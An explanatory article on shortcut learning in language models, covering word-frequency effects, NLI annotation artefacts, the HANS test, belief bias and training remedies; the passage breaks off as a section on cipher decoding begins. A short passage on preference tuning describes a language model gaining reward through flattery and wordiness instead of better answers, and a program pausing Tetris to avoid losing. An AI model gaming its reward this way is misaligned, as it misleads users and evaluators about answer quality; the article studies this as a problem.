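# Statistical shortcuts in language models: how word frequency, surface form and association can replace reasoning

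## How learning to predict text teaches shortcuts

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to each word or part of a word that could come next. Training adjusts the network's millions or billions of parameters until it predicts existing text well. Most of what the model can do with language comes from this training, and nobody writes the rules of grammar or arithmetic into it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models with some further training.

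Many features of a text help a model predict the next word without being what makes that word correct. A common word is more likely to come next than a rare one, and a word that has often followed the last three words will probably follow them again. Researchers call such a regularity a shortcut when a model relies on it to answer a question. The model's answer is right as long as the regularity holds. A model that uses a shortcut may also be able to work out the answer, so each case requires evidence of whether the answer depended on the shortcut or on the problem itself.

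### Tokens and the loss

Models handle text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At every position in a training text, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The loss at that position depends on just one of these numbers, the probability of the token that really came next:

loss = −ln p(true token)

With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. If the model gives the true token a probability of 1, the loss is 0. At 0.5 it is 0.693 nats, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this across the whole collection of text. Nobody has to label the right answers, because the correct next word is the one that occurs in the text, as teaching slides from Vassar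 College (2025) point out.

The loss depends only on the probability a model gives the true token, regardless of how the model arrived at it. Two models that give the true token a probability of 0.8 both have a loss of 0.22 nats, even if one followed the argument of the passage and the other relied on how often the word appears.

### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which gave an influential definition of shortcuts, illustrates them with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance on pictures that broke it. It had learned to classify the shapes by their position instead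 of their appearance.

Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules a network might learn by where they work. An overfitted rule gives right answers on the training items but fails on new items from the same source. A shortcut works on both but fails when the data change systematically, as when the shapes move. The intended rule, here the one based on shape, also works after that change. People decide which rule is intended, and the training pictures could not determine this because location and shape fit them equally well.

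In the simpler usage, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't the reason the answer is right. The 2020 definition instead applies the word to the rule and calls the cue a "shortcut feature". A "spurious correlation" is a statistical link between a cue and an answer that holds in one body of data but not in another. Many papers mix the terms, and Steinmann, Divo and colleagues tried to bring them under one formal definition in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024).

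A memorised answer helps with only one item, whereas a shortcut works on items the model has never met, which is why it can pass for understanding. But a model that has not memorised its answers may still not have learned the whole task. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small model on a million solutions of the 15 puzzle, the game of sliding numbered tiles into order, with each solution written as a sequence of tokens. The model solved 99.9% of random boards it had not seen, and it could not have stored the answers because the puzzle has over ten trillion starting positions. Yet on a board one move from finished, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training data held almost no easy boards.

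Using a shortcut also differs from exploiting a loophole, which is a flaw in how a test or a reward is scored. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that paused Tetris so that it could not lose, instead of learning to play. They count this as a shortcut in a broad sense, but the two problems call for different diagnoses. The Tetris program avoided the task, while the network with the stars and moons did the task and gave right answers for a reason that later stopped holding.

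### A worked example

Suppose each item in a yes/no task describes a parcel and asks whether it will arrive the same day. The correct answer is yes if the parcel was posted before noon and no otherwise, and half of the answers are yes. In the training data, the word "express" happens to appear in 90% of the yes items and 10% of the no items, so answering yes only when the word appears gives the right answer nine times in ten.

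A model that has learned nothing gives each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.693 nats per item. A model that has learned only the cue does best by giving a probability of 0.9 to the answer the cue points to. Its loss is then 0.105 nats on the 90% of items where the cue is right and 2.303 nats on the 10% where it is wrong, for an average of 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325. Learning the cue therefore reduces the loss by 53%, even though the model has learned nothing about noon.

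Learning a shortcut weakens the signal that would teach the true rule. In logistic regression, the simplest model for such a task, each item increases the weight of the true rule in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model currently gives to the right answer. When a shortcut raises p, this increase becomes smaller.

| Stage and items | Share of items | p (right answer) | Loss in nats | Push towards the rule |
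|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, all items | 100% | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| Cue learned, cue agrees | 90% | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.1 |
| Cue learned, cue disagrees | 10% | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.9 |
| Cue learned, average | 100% | – | 0.325 | 0.18 |

Only one item in ten still pushes the model strongly towards the rule, and the average push has fallen by almost two thirds. *Gradient Starvation* (2020), named after this effect, proves that in a simplified neural network with two linked features, strengthening the dominant feature makes the network respond less to the other.

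Now suppose the link reverses, and the cue agrees with the answer in only 10% of test items. A model that uses only the cue scores 10%, while random guessing would score 50%. The model's loss is 2.08 nats, three times the loss from guessing.

A model can keep relying on a shortcut after long training, even though the rule is always right and the push towards it never quite reaches zero. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested almost exactly this case in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Each of their 1,000 training items was a list of 300 numbers: a cue that agreed with the answer 90% of the time, the answer itself, and 298 numbers of random noise. They made the cue ten times as large as the answer, to imitate the kind of cue that models pick up first. The model got every training item right, but it scored under 40% on test items where the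 link between cue and answer was reversed, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

That is better than the 10% a model would score by following the cue alone, but worse than chance. The model was right on about 90% of the test items where the cue agreed with the correct answer and about 30% of those where it did not. This split explains how the model could be perfect in training. It could use the cue for most items and, because the noise differs from item to item, weight the noise to correct the hundred or so exceptions one at a time. It therefore fitted the exceptions, which should have taught it the rule, by something close to memorising them.

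Puli and colleagues set the strength of the cue by hand and used a linear model, but they found the same dependence on the cue in neural networks. Their result suggests that the data alone don't explain this dependence, because the model could have reduced the loss to zero by using the true feature. When they changed the loss function to favour equal confidence on all items, models relied less on the cue in several image and language tasks.

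### Pretraining and simple statistics

Developers usually train a chatbot in three stages, and the model can learn shortcuts in any of them. The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The cues it can use at this stage are the statistics of the language itself.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, measured how far three such statistics account for what models predict. The first was a word's frequency, and the second was its 5-gram probability, which is how often the word follows the four words before it. For the third, they represented words as lists of numbers that reflect their meaning and computed how similar a word was to the average of the words in its context. They collected 1,418 copies of models saved at different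 points in pretraining, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and three network designs. They then fitted a regression that used the three statistics to predict the log-probability (the logarithm of the probability) that each copy gave a word. The test sentences did not occur in any model's training data.

All the models went through the same phases in the same order. In the first phase, the influence of word frequency rose steeply and that of similarity of meaning rose with it, while probability based on five-word sequences (5-grams) had no positive effect. In the second phase, word frequency lost influence and 5-gram probability gained it. The changes then slowed and levelled off. A separate analysis showed the intermediate steps: the models' predictions matched single-word frequencies best at first, then two-word sequences, and so on up to five-word sequences.

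When the frequency effect peaked, the three statistics explained 86% to 98% of the variation in log-probabilities, depending on the model. That share then fell, but after the earliest training steps it stayed at or above half, even in the largest models. Models also continued to give common words more probability than the 5-gram figures would justify.

These percentages do not measure how much of a model's behaviour consists of shortcuts. Frequent words really are more likely to come next, so a perfect predictor would also correlate with frequency. The 98% figure also comes from early in training, when the models were still poor. The fit fell furthest in the largest models, in the same phase that they began to beat the smaller ones on standard benchmarks, and Michaelov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had begun using more complex cues. The study does show that models learn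 simple statistics before anything else they might use, like the word "express" in the parcel example.

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stayed level, dropped within a short stretch of training, then levelled off again. The drop came at nearly the same time in runs with different random seeds, so its timing depended mainly on the token and its context. The times at which tokens were learned were consistent with the common view that models learn frequent tokens and short dependencies first.

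*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) found that models learning an artificial language systematically predicted, at an early stage, sequences that had never occurred in their training data. The models learned broad grammatical patterns first and the restrictions on those patterns later. Early learning can therefore be both abstract and statistical, and a model may overextend a sentence pattern as readily as it overuses a common word.

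### Instruction tuning and preference tuning

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In the second stage, instruction tuning, developers train it on example requests paired with good answers. This data set is far smaller than the pretraining data, and the model could use any regularity in it as a cue. If most questions with a certain phrasing had the answer "no", using that phrasing to predict "no" would lower the loss, just as using "express" does.

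It is hard to tell from a finished model whether a tendency came from pretraining or instruction tuning. To separate the two, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction data and on each other's, with three random seeds for each combination. They scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the question pulls the answer towards it. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data.

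Instruction tuning still changed individual scores substantially. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency for prior beliefs to sway judgements of whether an argument is valid, the original tuning moved T5 from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo from 0.04 to −0.32, on a scale from −1 to 1. Cognitive biases are also not quite the same as shortcuts. But given the experiment, it is unsafe to attribute a tendency to the instruction data just because the tendency became visible after instruction tuning.

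The third stage is preference tuning. People compare two answers to the same request, and training raises the probability of the kind of answer they prefer. Longer, politer or more agreeable answers often win these comparisons, whatever their quality. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out what follows for a common method, direct preference optimisation, in a simplified model that adds up weighted features of an answer. Near the starting point, the change in the weights, θ, settles where

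Σθ = (2/β) μ

Here μ is the average difference between preferred and rejected answers on each feature, Σ describes how large these differences are and how they vary together, and β is a constant that limits how far tuning can move the model. A cue such as length generally gains weight if preferred answers are longer on average, or if differences in length go together with differences in quality, so that some of the weight for quality shifts to length. Collecting more comparisons from the same source does not remove this weight, because μ and Σ stay the same. Moya and colleagues instead propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in the cue. In their experiments with neural networks and large language models, ties reduced dependence on the cue.

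Removing a cue can do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that preference tuning greatly amplifies a slight preference for long answers in the comparison data. But it also cites a study in which two methods of removing the effect of length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled failures on requests where people did prefer the longer answer. Length sometimes indicates a fuller answer, so whether it is informative or misleading can depend on the request.

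At this stage, many developers first train a reward model to imitate people's judgements, then train the language model to score well with it. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) counts wordiness, tone and flattery as shortcuts when a reward model gives high rewards for them. Rewarding these cues in place of quality creates a loophole, because the language model can raise its score without giving better answers.

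### How researchers detect a shortcut

A high score on items from the same source as the training data cannot reveal a shortcut, because the cue and the rule give the same answers there. To detect a shortcut, researchers can test the model on items where the cue no longer predicts the answer. Geirhos and colleagues retell a similar case from animal research, in which rats seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. Another check is to give a very simple program only the cue. If the program scores well, the test cannot distinguish a model that uses the cue from one that uses the rule, as happened with inference tests that models could answer from clue words.

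A minimal pair gives finer control because its two inputs differ in only one small respect, so a change in the answer can be attributed to that difference. Two edits are useful in the parcel example. Changing "express" to "standard" while keeping the time of posting the same should not affect the answer. Changing the time from 10 am to 3 pm while keeping "express" should reverse it. A model that relies on the cue will change its answer when the word changes but not when the time does.

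Researchers often measure the shift in log-odds, here ln p(yes) − ln p(no), because it can reveal an influence too weak to flip the answer. In the worked example, removing "express" changes the cue-only model's log-odds from +2.2 to −2.2, while changing the time has no effect. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, apply the same logic to preference tuning. For pairs of answers that differ only in the cue, they calculate how much more the tuning has favoured one answer than the other. They measure reliance on the cue by averaging the squares of these differences, so a model that the cue does not affect scores zero.

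All of this requires someone to suspect the cue first. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, uses a language model for part of that work. The model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that the task does not logically need. Each proposal comes with a true-or-false test that a computer can run on any text. Another model later produces edited texts for checking whether a pattern affects the classifier.

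An edit that replaces a word may also make the sentence rarer or odder, and the answer may change for that reason. The result from a single pair may be due to chance, so experimenters need many pairs. A fall in accuracy shows that the cue contributed to the answers, but not that it was the only influence. The model of Puli and colleagues relied heavily on its cue and still scored well above 10%.

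A shortcut found on one task therefore does not prove that the model never reasons. The same model may apply the true rule on other tasks, or on the same task when no convenient cue is present. Geirhos and colleagues recommend not crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut adequately explains its results, but they add that networks may still have such abilities. Bhatia's model failed a puzzle that a six-year-old could finish, but it solved nearly all of the scrambled boards, so it would be wrong to conclude that it had no method for them.

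## Inference tests answered from clue words

Natural language inference is the task of deciding what one sentence implies about another. The system receives a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and a second sentence called the hypothesis. If the premise makes the hypothesis true, the right label is entailment, as with "There are animals outdoors". "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the premise doesn't settle whether it is true. Many practical tasks involve the same judgement, such as checking that each sentence of a summary follows from the document.

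### A classifier that never saw the premise

The right label depends on both sentences, so a system that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than guess. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested this on two widely used datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, wrote the hypotheses for both datasets, three for each premise they received and one for each label.

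Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple program that looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on only the hypotheses and their labels. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, while always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

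To find the clues, they calculated how much more often each word occurred with a label than it would by chance, a measure called pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Negations such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" pointed to contradiction. General or vague words such as "animal", "outdoors", "some" and "various" pointed to entailment. Neutral hypotheses often contained adjectives like "tall" and "sad", or a reason introduced by "because".

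These clues probably come from the workers' habits. Someone who needs a sentence that must be true can replace "dog" with "animal", or an exact number with "some". Adding a purpose is a quick way to write something that might be true, and adding a negation is a quick way to write a contradiction. The instructions may have encouraged these habits, since the example of the two dogs comes from SNLI's guidelines and contains both "animals" and "outdoors". The word "cat" was also a sign of contradiction in SNLI, probably because so many premises described photos of dogs.

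Researchers use the term "annotation artefacts" for such traces of how people wrote the data. Hypothesis length was also an artefact, since about half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral. Even the most informative words were fairly rare, so the program's score came from many clues.

Gururangan and colleagues then tested three stronger models that read both sentences. They called an item easy if fastText, the premise-blind program, had labelled it correctly, and hard otherwise. The best model scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on its hard ones, and 87.6% and 64.1% on MultiNLI's first test set. The overall scores had therefore made the models look better at inference than they were. But 72.7% is far above the third expected from guessing, so the model must have learned something from the premise, or from clues that fastText could not use.

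The problem went beyond these two datasets. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) cites work by Poliak and colleagues in which models that saw only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. Having a language model write the hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a classifier trained on SNLI without the premises scored 72% on SNLI's test items and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4, so GPT-4 seems to have used many of the same give-away words.

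A low premise-blind score is not enough to show that a test measures inference. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote items over three rounds to fool strong models. On the last two rounds, a premise-blind model scored 42.6% and 41.5%, still above chance, but the same kind of model with access to the premise scored only 43.3% and 43.0%. The evidence is better when the premise makes a large difference to the score. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, Google's Gemma-3-27B had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed answers and false ones) of 87 on the standard items and 24 without the premise, below the 33 expected from guessing.

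### The HANS test

A model can read both sentences and still take a shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models compared the sentences' words and largely ignored their structure. They described three such heuristics and built HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs. The heuristics give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest.

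One of the models tested on HANS was BERT, a Google language model that was then among the best. After further training on MultiNLI, it scored 84% on that dataset's own test. HANS has only two possible answers, that the hypothesis follows or that it doesn't, so guessing would score 50%.

| Heuristic | Assumption | Pair on which it fails | BERT where it works | BERT where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
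| Word overlap | The premise entails any sentence built from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | The premise entails any complete clause or phrase inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

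BERT almost always answered "entailment", whatever the sentences meant. Training on MultiNLI could have taught it to do this, because the word-overlap heuristic was right for 2,158 pairs in the training data and wrong for 261, an accuracy of 89%. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these without giving up the first shortcut by adding a second one that treats this pattern as a sign of contradiction.

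BERT could probably tell subjects from objects, since earlier tests had found that the same version was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires this distinction. Yet it scored 0% on pairs in which the subject and object changed places, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". McCoy and colleagues concluded that training on MultiNLI had not taught BERT how such knowledge bears on inference.

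BERT did not always apply the heuristics. When a clause followed "if" or a similar word, BERT correctly labeled that clause as not implied by the sentence about half the time. It always labeled the other clause as implied, although "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" does not imply that the lawyer danced.

HANS is also harder for people than MultiNLI. Ninety-five crowd workers averaged 76% on it, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so the heuristics don't seem to explain their mistakes.

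In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a training method that uses written guidance about a task improved the HANS scores of Llama and Qwen models, mostly on pairs where the hypothesis does not follow. These newer models had also learned inference from a small part of MultiNLI, and they evidently still had errors of this kind to correct.

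### Familiar statements and common verbs

Large language models can answer inference questions after seeing only a few examples, so they don't depend on one dataset's artefacts as BERT did. But they can use other cues learned in pretraining. McKenna, Li and colleagues suspected that the models would accept a hypothesis if it was familiar from the training text or if its wording was more common than the premise's. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023), they tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-540B with four worked examples in each prompt.

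To measure familiarity, the researchers asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, without showing it the premise. They then replaced the verb phrase of each premise at random but kept the names, so the correct answer was nearly always no. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails that Bush is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. GPT-3.5 still answered that the hypothesis followed in 41.3% of cases when it had called the hypothesis true and 18.8% when it had not, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. A manual check found that 9.6% of the random premises happened to entail the hypothesis, too few to account for GPT-3.5's 41.3%.

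Another experiment changed the names in each item but kept the logic the same. For example, "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the same holds for any other country and food. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the true entailments in the original items. This fell to 75.7% with labels such as "location X" and "food Y", to 66.5% with rare real names and to 55.3% with common ones. McKenna and colleagues concluded that the models use names to retrieve remembered statements. The edited sentences were also odder than the originals, which could have lowered the scores, but oddness doesn't easily explain why common names lowered them more than rare ones in all three models.

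General terms tend to be more frequent than specific ones, so common wording can be a useful cue to entailment. For example, sprinting entails running, and "run" is more common than "sprint". McKenna and colleagues estimated the frequency of each verb phrase from Google's counts of words in books. They again used random premises, but replaced the names with labels so that the models could not rely on remembered facts. When the hypothesis used more common wording than the premise, LLaMA was 1.6 times as likely to wrongly predict entailment, GPT-3.5 1.8 times and PaLM 2.0 times.

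On a scale of overall performance where 0 is random and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on items where familiarity pointed to the right answer and 10.8 where it pointed to the wrong one. Misleading frequency cues lowered each model's score by about 10 points. The effect of familiarity also varied by dataset. On RTE-1, PaLM lost only 3.7 points when familiarity was misleading, whereas GPT-3.5 lost 37.1. Some ability therefore remained after these controls, and McKenna and colleagues left open whether it came from inference or from other cues.

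LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained, so instruction tuning cannot have caused their errors. GPT-3.5 made the same errors after further training. Telling it to ignore whether the statements were true lowered its two rates of false entailment only slightly, from 41.3% to 39.0% and from 18.8% to 17.6%. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) therefore separates this familiarity bias from the premise-blind results on SNLI. Both let a model answer from the hypothesis alone, but the familiarity bias comes from facts learned in pretraining, while the SNLI results come from the way people wrote that dataset.

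Later models still showed the frequency effect. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, tested Llama-3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-7B, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. All four scored 8 to 14 points lower on items where the verb frequencies pointed to the wrong answer. The 70-billion-parameter model had the best scores on both kinds of item but also the widest gap between them. The study tested no larger models, so its results don't show how much the best models of 2026 rely on word frequency.

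### People and believable conclusions

People also let what they know interfere with logic, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. An example is the argument "All cats are animals; some animals live in houses; so some cats live in houses". The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the animals in houses might all be dogs. The flaw is easier to see if the second statement is "some animals bark" and the conclusion is "some cats bark". In a 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

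Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave new logic problems to people and to several models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of PaLM 2. In the simplest problems, they had to work out what follows if, say, puddles are bigger than seas. People and models were mostly right, and believability had no significant effect on their accuracy. On syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, both were more accurate when belief and logic agreed. Their main error was accepting believable conclusions that didn't follow from the premises. The smaller PaLM 2 model and DeepMind's Chinchilla relied more on believability than on validity, while the larger models were better at recognising valid arguments.

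The similarity was weaker in the Wason task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. If the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other, and the cards show D, F, 3 and 7, the right choice is D and 7. People tend to choose D and 3, the cards named in the rule. Both people and models did better when the rule was realistic, such as a minimum age for drinking. But models chose the named cards less often than people did, and more often chose a card like F, which is irrelevant to the rule. Some of these differences depended on how the researchers scored the models' answers.

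Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the shared bias. Models may copy mistakes from human writing, or people and models may each learn to favour believable conclusions because most conclusions they encounter are both believable and true. On the second explanation, relying on believability works well in ordinary life but takes the place of reasoning in a test of logic.

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites later experiments that found the bias beyond syllogisms, in several other rules of logic. But in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), current models excelled at the formal structure of syllogisms and struggled to judge plausibility, the reverse of the usual human pattern. Both findings can be true, because a model can be good at logic overall and still make most of its mistakes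 where belief and logic conflict.

*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a 2026 competition that scored systems on both accuracy and the content effect (CE). The organisers calculated CE by averaging the accuracy gap between valid and invalid arguments and the gap between plausible and implausible ones. They then divided overall accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + CE), so a system that did well on only some of these types of argument lost much of its score.

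In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) asked 142 people and 46 models about simple everyday situations. Of the models, 42 were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. In one item, coffee is on a table and someone turns on the stove. When asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder, 79% of people correctly chose colder. When the word "coffee" was changed to "stew", fewer than 1% chose colder.

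People averaged 71% on the main test. Across the open-weight models, results on individual items correlated with people's, and two simple measures of how predictable the wording was did not explain the correlation. Gemma-4-12b matched people most closely, though it scored only 61%. Its results correlated with human accuracy at 0.89 across question categories. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 scored well above people, at 87% and 90%, but their answers resembled people's less.

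These shared errors weaken the common argument that a model cannot reason if changing an irrelevant word makes it fail, because the same argument would show that people cannot reason. Lapses of attention do not fully explain people's errors, since a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw an item again. But Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that some items were ambiguous. For example, a reader may sensibly assume that someone who turns on a stove next to a stew means to heat the stew.

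People and models may not reach their errors in the same way, because models learned from human text and could reproduce human mistakes by a different process. Studdiford and Lupyan looked for that process in the models' attention heads, which pass information between tokens. Some heads responded mainly to changes that should affect the answer, such as "North" to "South", while others responded mainly to changes that should not, such as "painting" to "mountain". Switching off the second group reduced the similarity between the models' answers and people's answers more than switching off the first group or a random selection of heads did.

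This is good evidence that sensitivity to content helps these models produce human-like answers. It is weaker evidence about people, because the researchers could not alter their brains in the same way. Switching off the content-sensitive heads also did more damage to the models' accuracy, so the answers may have become less human-like partly because of a general decline. The models also had heads that tracked the abstract relations, so an error on one item doesn't show that a model has no representation of the rule.

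### Training against the cue

The most direct remedy is to add training examples on which the heuristic fails. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs built like those in HANS, equal to about 8% of MultiNLI. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its score on MultiNLI rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. So the model could learn the distinctions when its training data included examples that depended on them.

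BERT might have learned only the sentence patterns in the new pairs, so McCoy and colleagues repeated the training with some patterns left out. The training still helped with some of the omitted patterns, raising BERT's accuracy from 0% to 100% on sentences with subject and object swapped. But accuracy fell from 100% to 0% on passive sentences where the hypothesis does follow, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which implies "The tourists supported the authors". The added data still contained passives where the hypothesis did not follow, and BERT had probably learned to answer no to every passive. On a separate test of comparisons, its accuracy on the critical items rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

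Deleting examples that contain a cue can create a new cue. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if researchers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and a model can learn to treat it as evidence against contradiction. Deletion can also remove examples that teach a model something useful. "Animal" is a clue to entailment in SNLI, but a model still needs to learn that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

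Training on counterfactual data is a remedy for models' reliance on familiar statements. These data pair valid inferences with statements that are false in the real world, so a model cannot answer by remembering what is true. Cheng and colleagues trained their four models on such a dataset and compared their scores before and after. The table separates items where word frequency points to the right answer from items where it is misleading.

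| Model | Helpful cue, before | Helpful cue, after | Misleading cue, before | Misleading cue, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 74.0 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 73.5 | 80.8 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 83.6 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 84.3 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 69.7 |

Nearly all of the improvement was on items where word frequency helped, because the training dataset removed the link between labels and real-world truth but strongly linked labels to word frequency. In entailed pairs, the hypothesis's verbs were on average almost six times as frequent as the premise's. In the other pairs, the premise's verbs were about three times as frequent as the hypothesis's.

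The link between word frequency and entailment partly reflects how language is used. In WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, Cheng and colleagues found that general verbs were about three times as frequent as the specific verbs beneath them. A specific verb entails the general one, as "whisper" entails "talk", so many valid inferences go from a rarer word to a more common one. The frequency rule fails when the specific word is more common, or when a common word is unrelated to the premise.

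Another remedy, product-of-experts training, starts with a model that receives only the cue. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a version of the language model ELECTRA that receives only the hypothesis. Developers multiply this model's probabilities by those of the main model and train the main model on the combined prediction. When the cue already gives the right answer, the loss is small and the main model changes little, so it learns mostly from items where the cue gives the wrong answer.

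The method can only correct for cues that the first model captures. *UNMASK* applied it to BERT and measured accuracy on the HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading. Ordinary training gave 9.5%. Correcting for single clue words, found by the same kind of measure that Gururangan and colleagues used, raised this to 40%. Adding more complex cues, such as the relative length of the two sentences and combinations of words across them, raised it to 54%, but BERT's MultiNLI score fell by about one point. Results varied widely between runs, so the size of the gain from the more complex cues is uncertain.

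Other cues can remain because, as in the parcel example, training does less to teach a model anything else once it can predict most answers from one cue. When researchers remove that cue, training favours whatever now predicts the answers, which may be the intended rule or a second cue that the model had not needed before.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, tried to avoid naming the cue at all. Their method looks at the gradient of each training example, the direction in which that example pushes the model's parameters. It gives the example a shortcut score:

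S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5)

The value A measures how closely an example's gradient agrees with the gradient from a small set of trusted examples, on a scale from −1 to 1. R is the share of the example's gradient that comes from the final answer rather than the steps before it. Each example's training weight is e^(−3S), where S depends on A and R. If A is 0 and R is 0.7, S is 0.5 and the example has 22% of its normal influence. The method also removes parts of the gradient that it treats as harmful.

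Cao and colleagues tested this on three artificial tasks. In one, the model had to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether the first number was at least 5. Across the three tasks, ordinary training averaged 68.8% accuracy overall and 19.4% on items where the shortcut gave the wrong answer. The new method reached 92.5% overall and 87.9% on those items. The rival method with the highest overall accuracy, which removes harmful training examples, reached 76.0% and 47.7%. Reducing the weights without altering the gradients gave 75.2% and 40.1%, so most of the gain required doing both.

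The model had 3.2 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the models that Cheng and colleagues tested, and each task had 2,000 training examples. The method also needs trusted examples that follow the true rule. Cao and colleagues could generate 500 for each task because they had written the rules. For ordinary language, someone would have to collect examples free of the shortcut without knowing what the shortcut was.

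## Common wording is handled better than rare wording

In the inference tests, models tended to accept a conclusion if its wording was more common than the premise's. They also do better with common text in tasks where meaning is irrelevant and a fixed procedure leads to one right answer, such as decoding a simple cipher.

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a set number of places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Counting back the same number of places decodes the message. This procedure deals with one letter at a time, so it should work equally well on a sensible sentence and a random list of words. The most common version online is rot-13, a shift of 13, which people use in forums to hide spoilers and puzzle hints.

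### Probable and improbable answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode messages in rot-13. Autoregression means predicting each token from those before it, and the "embers" are the traces this leaves on other tasks.

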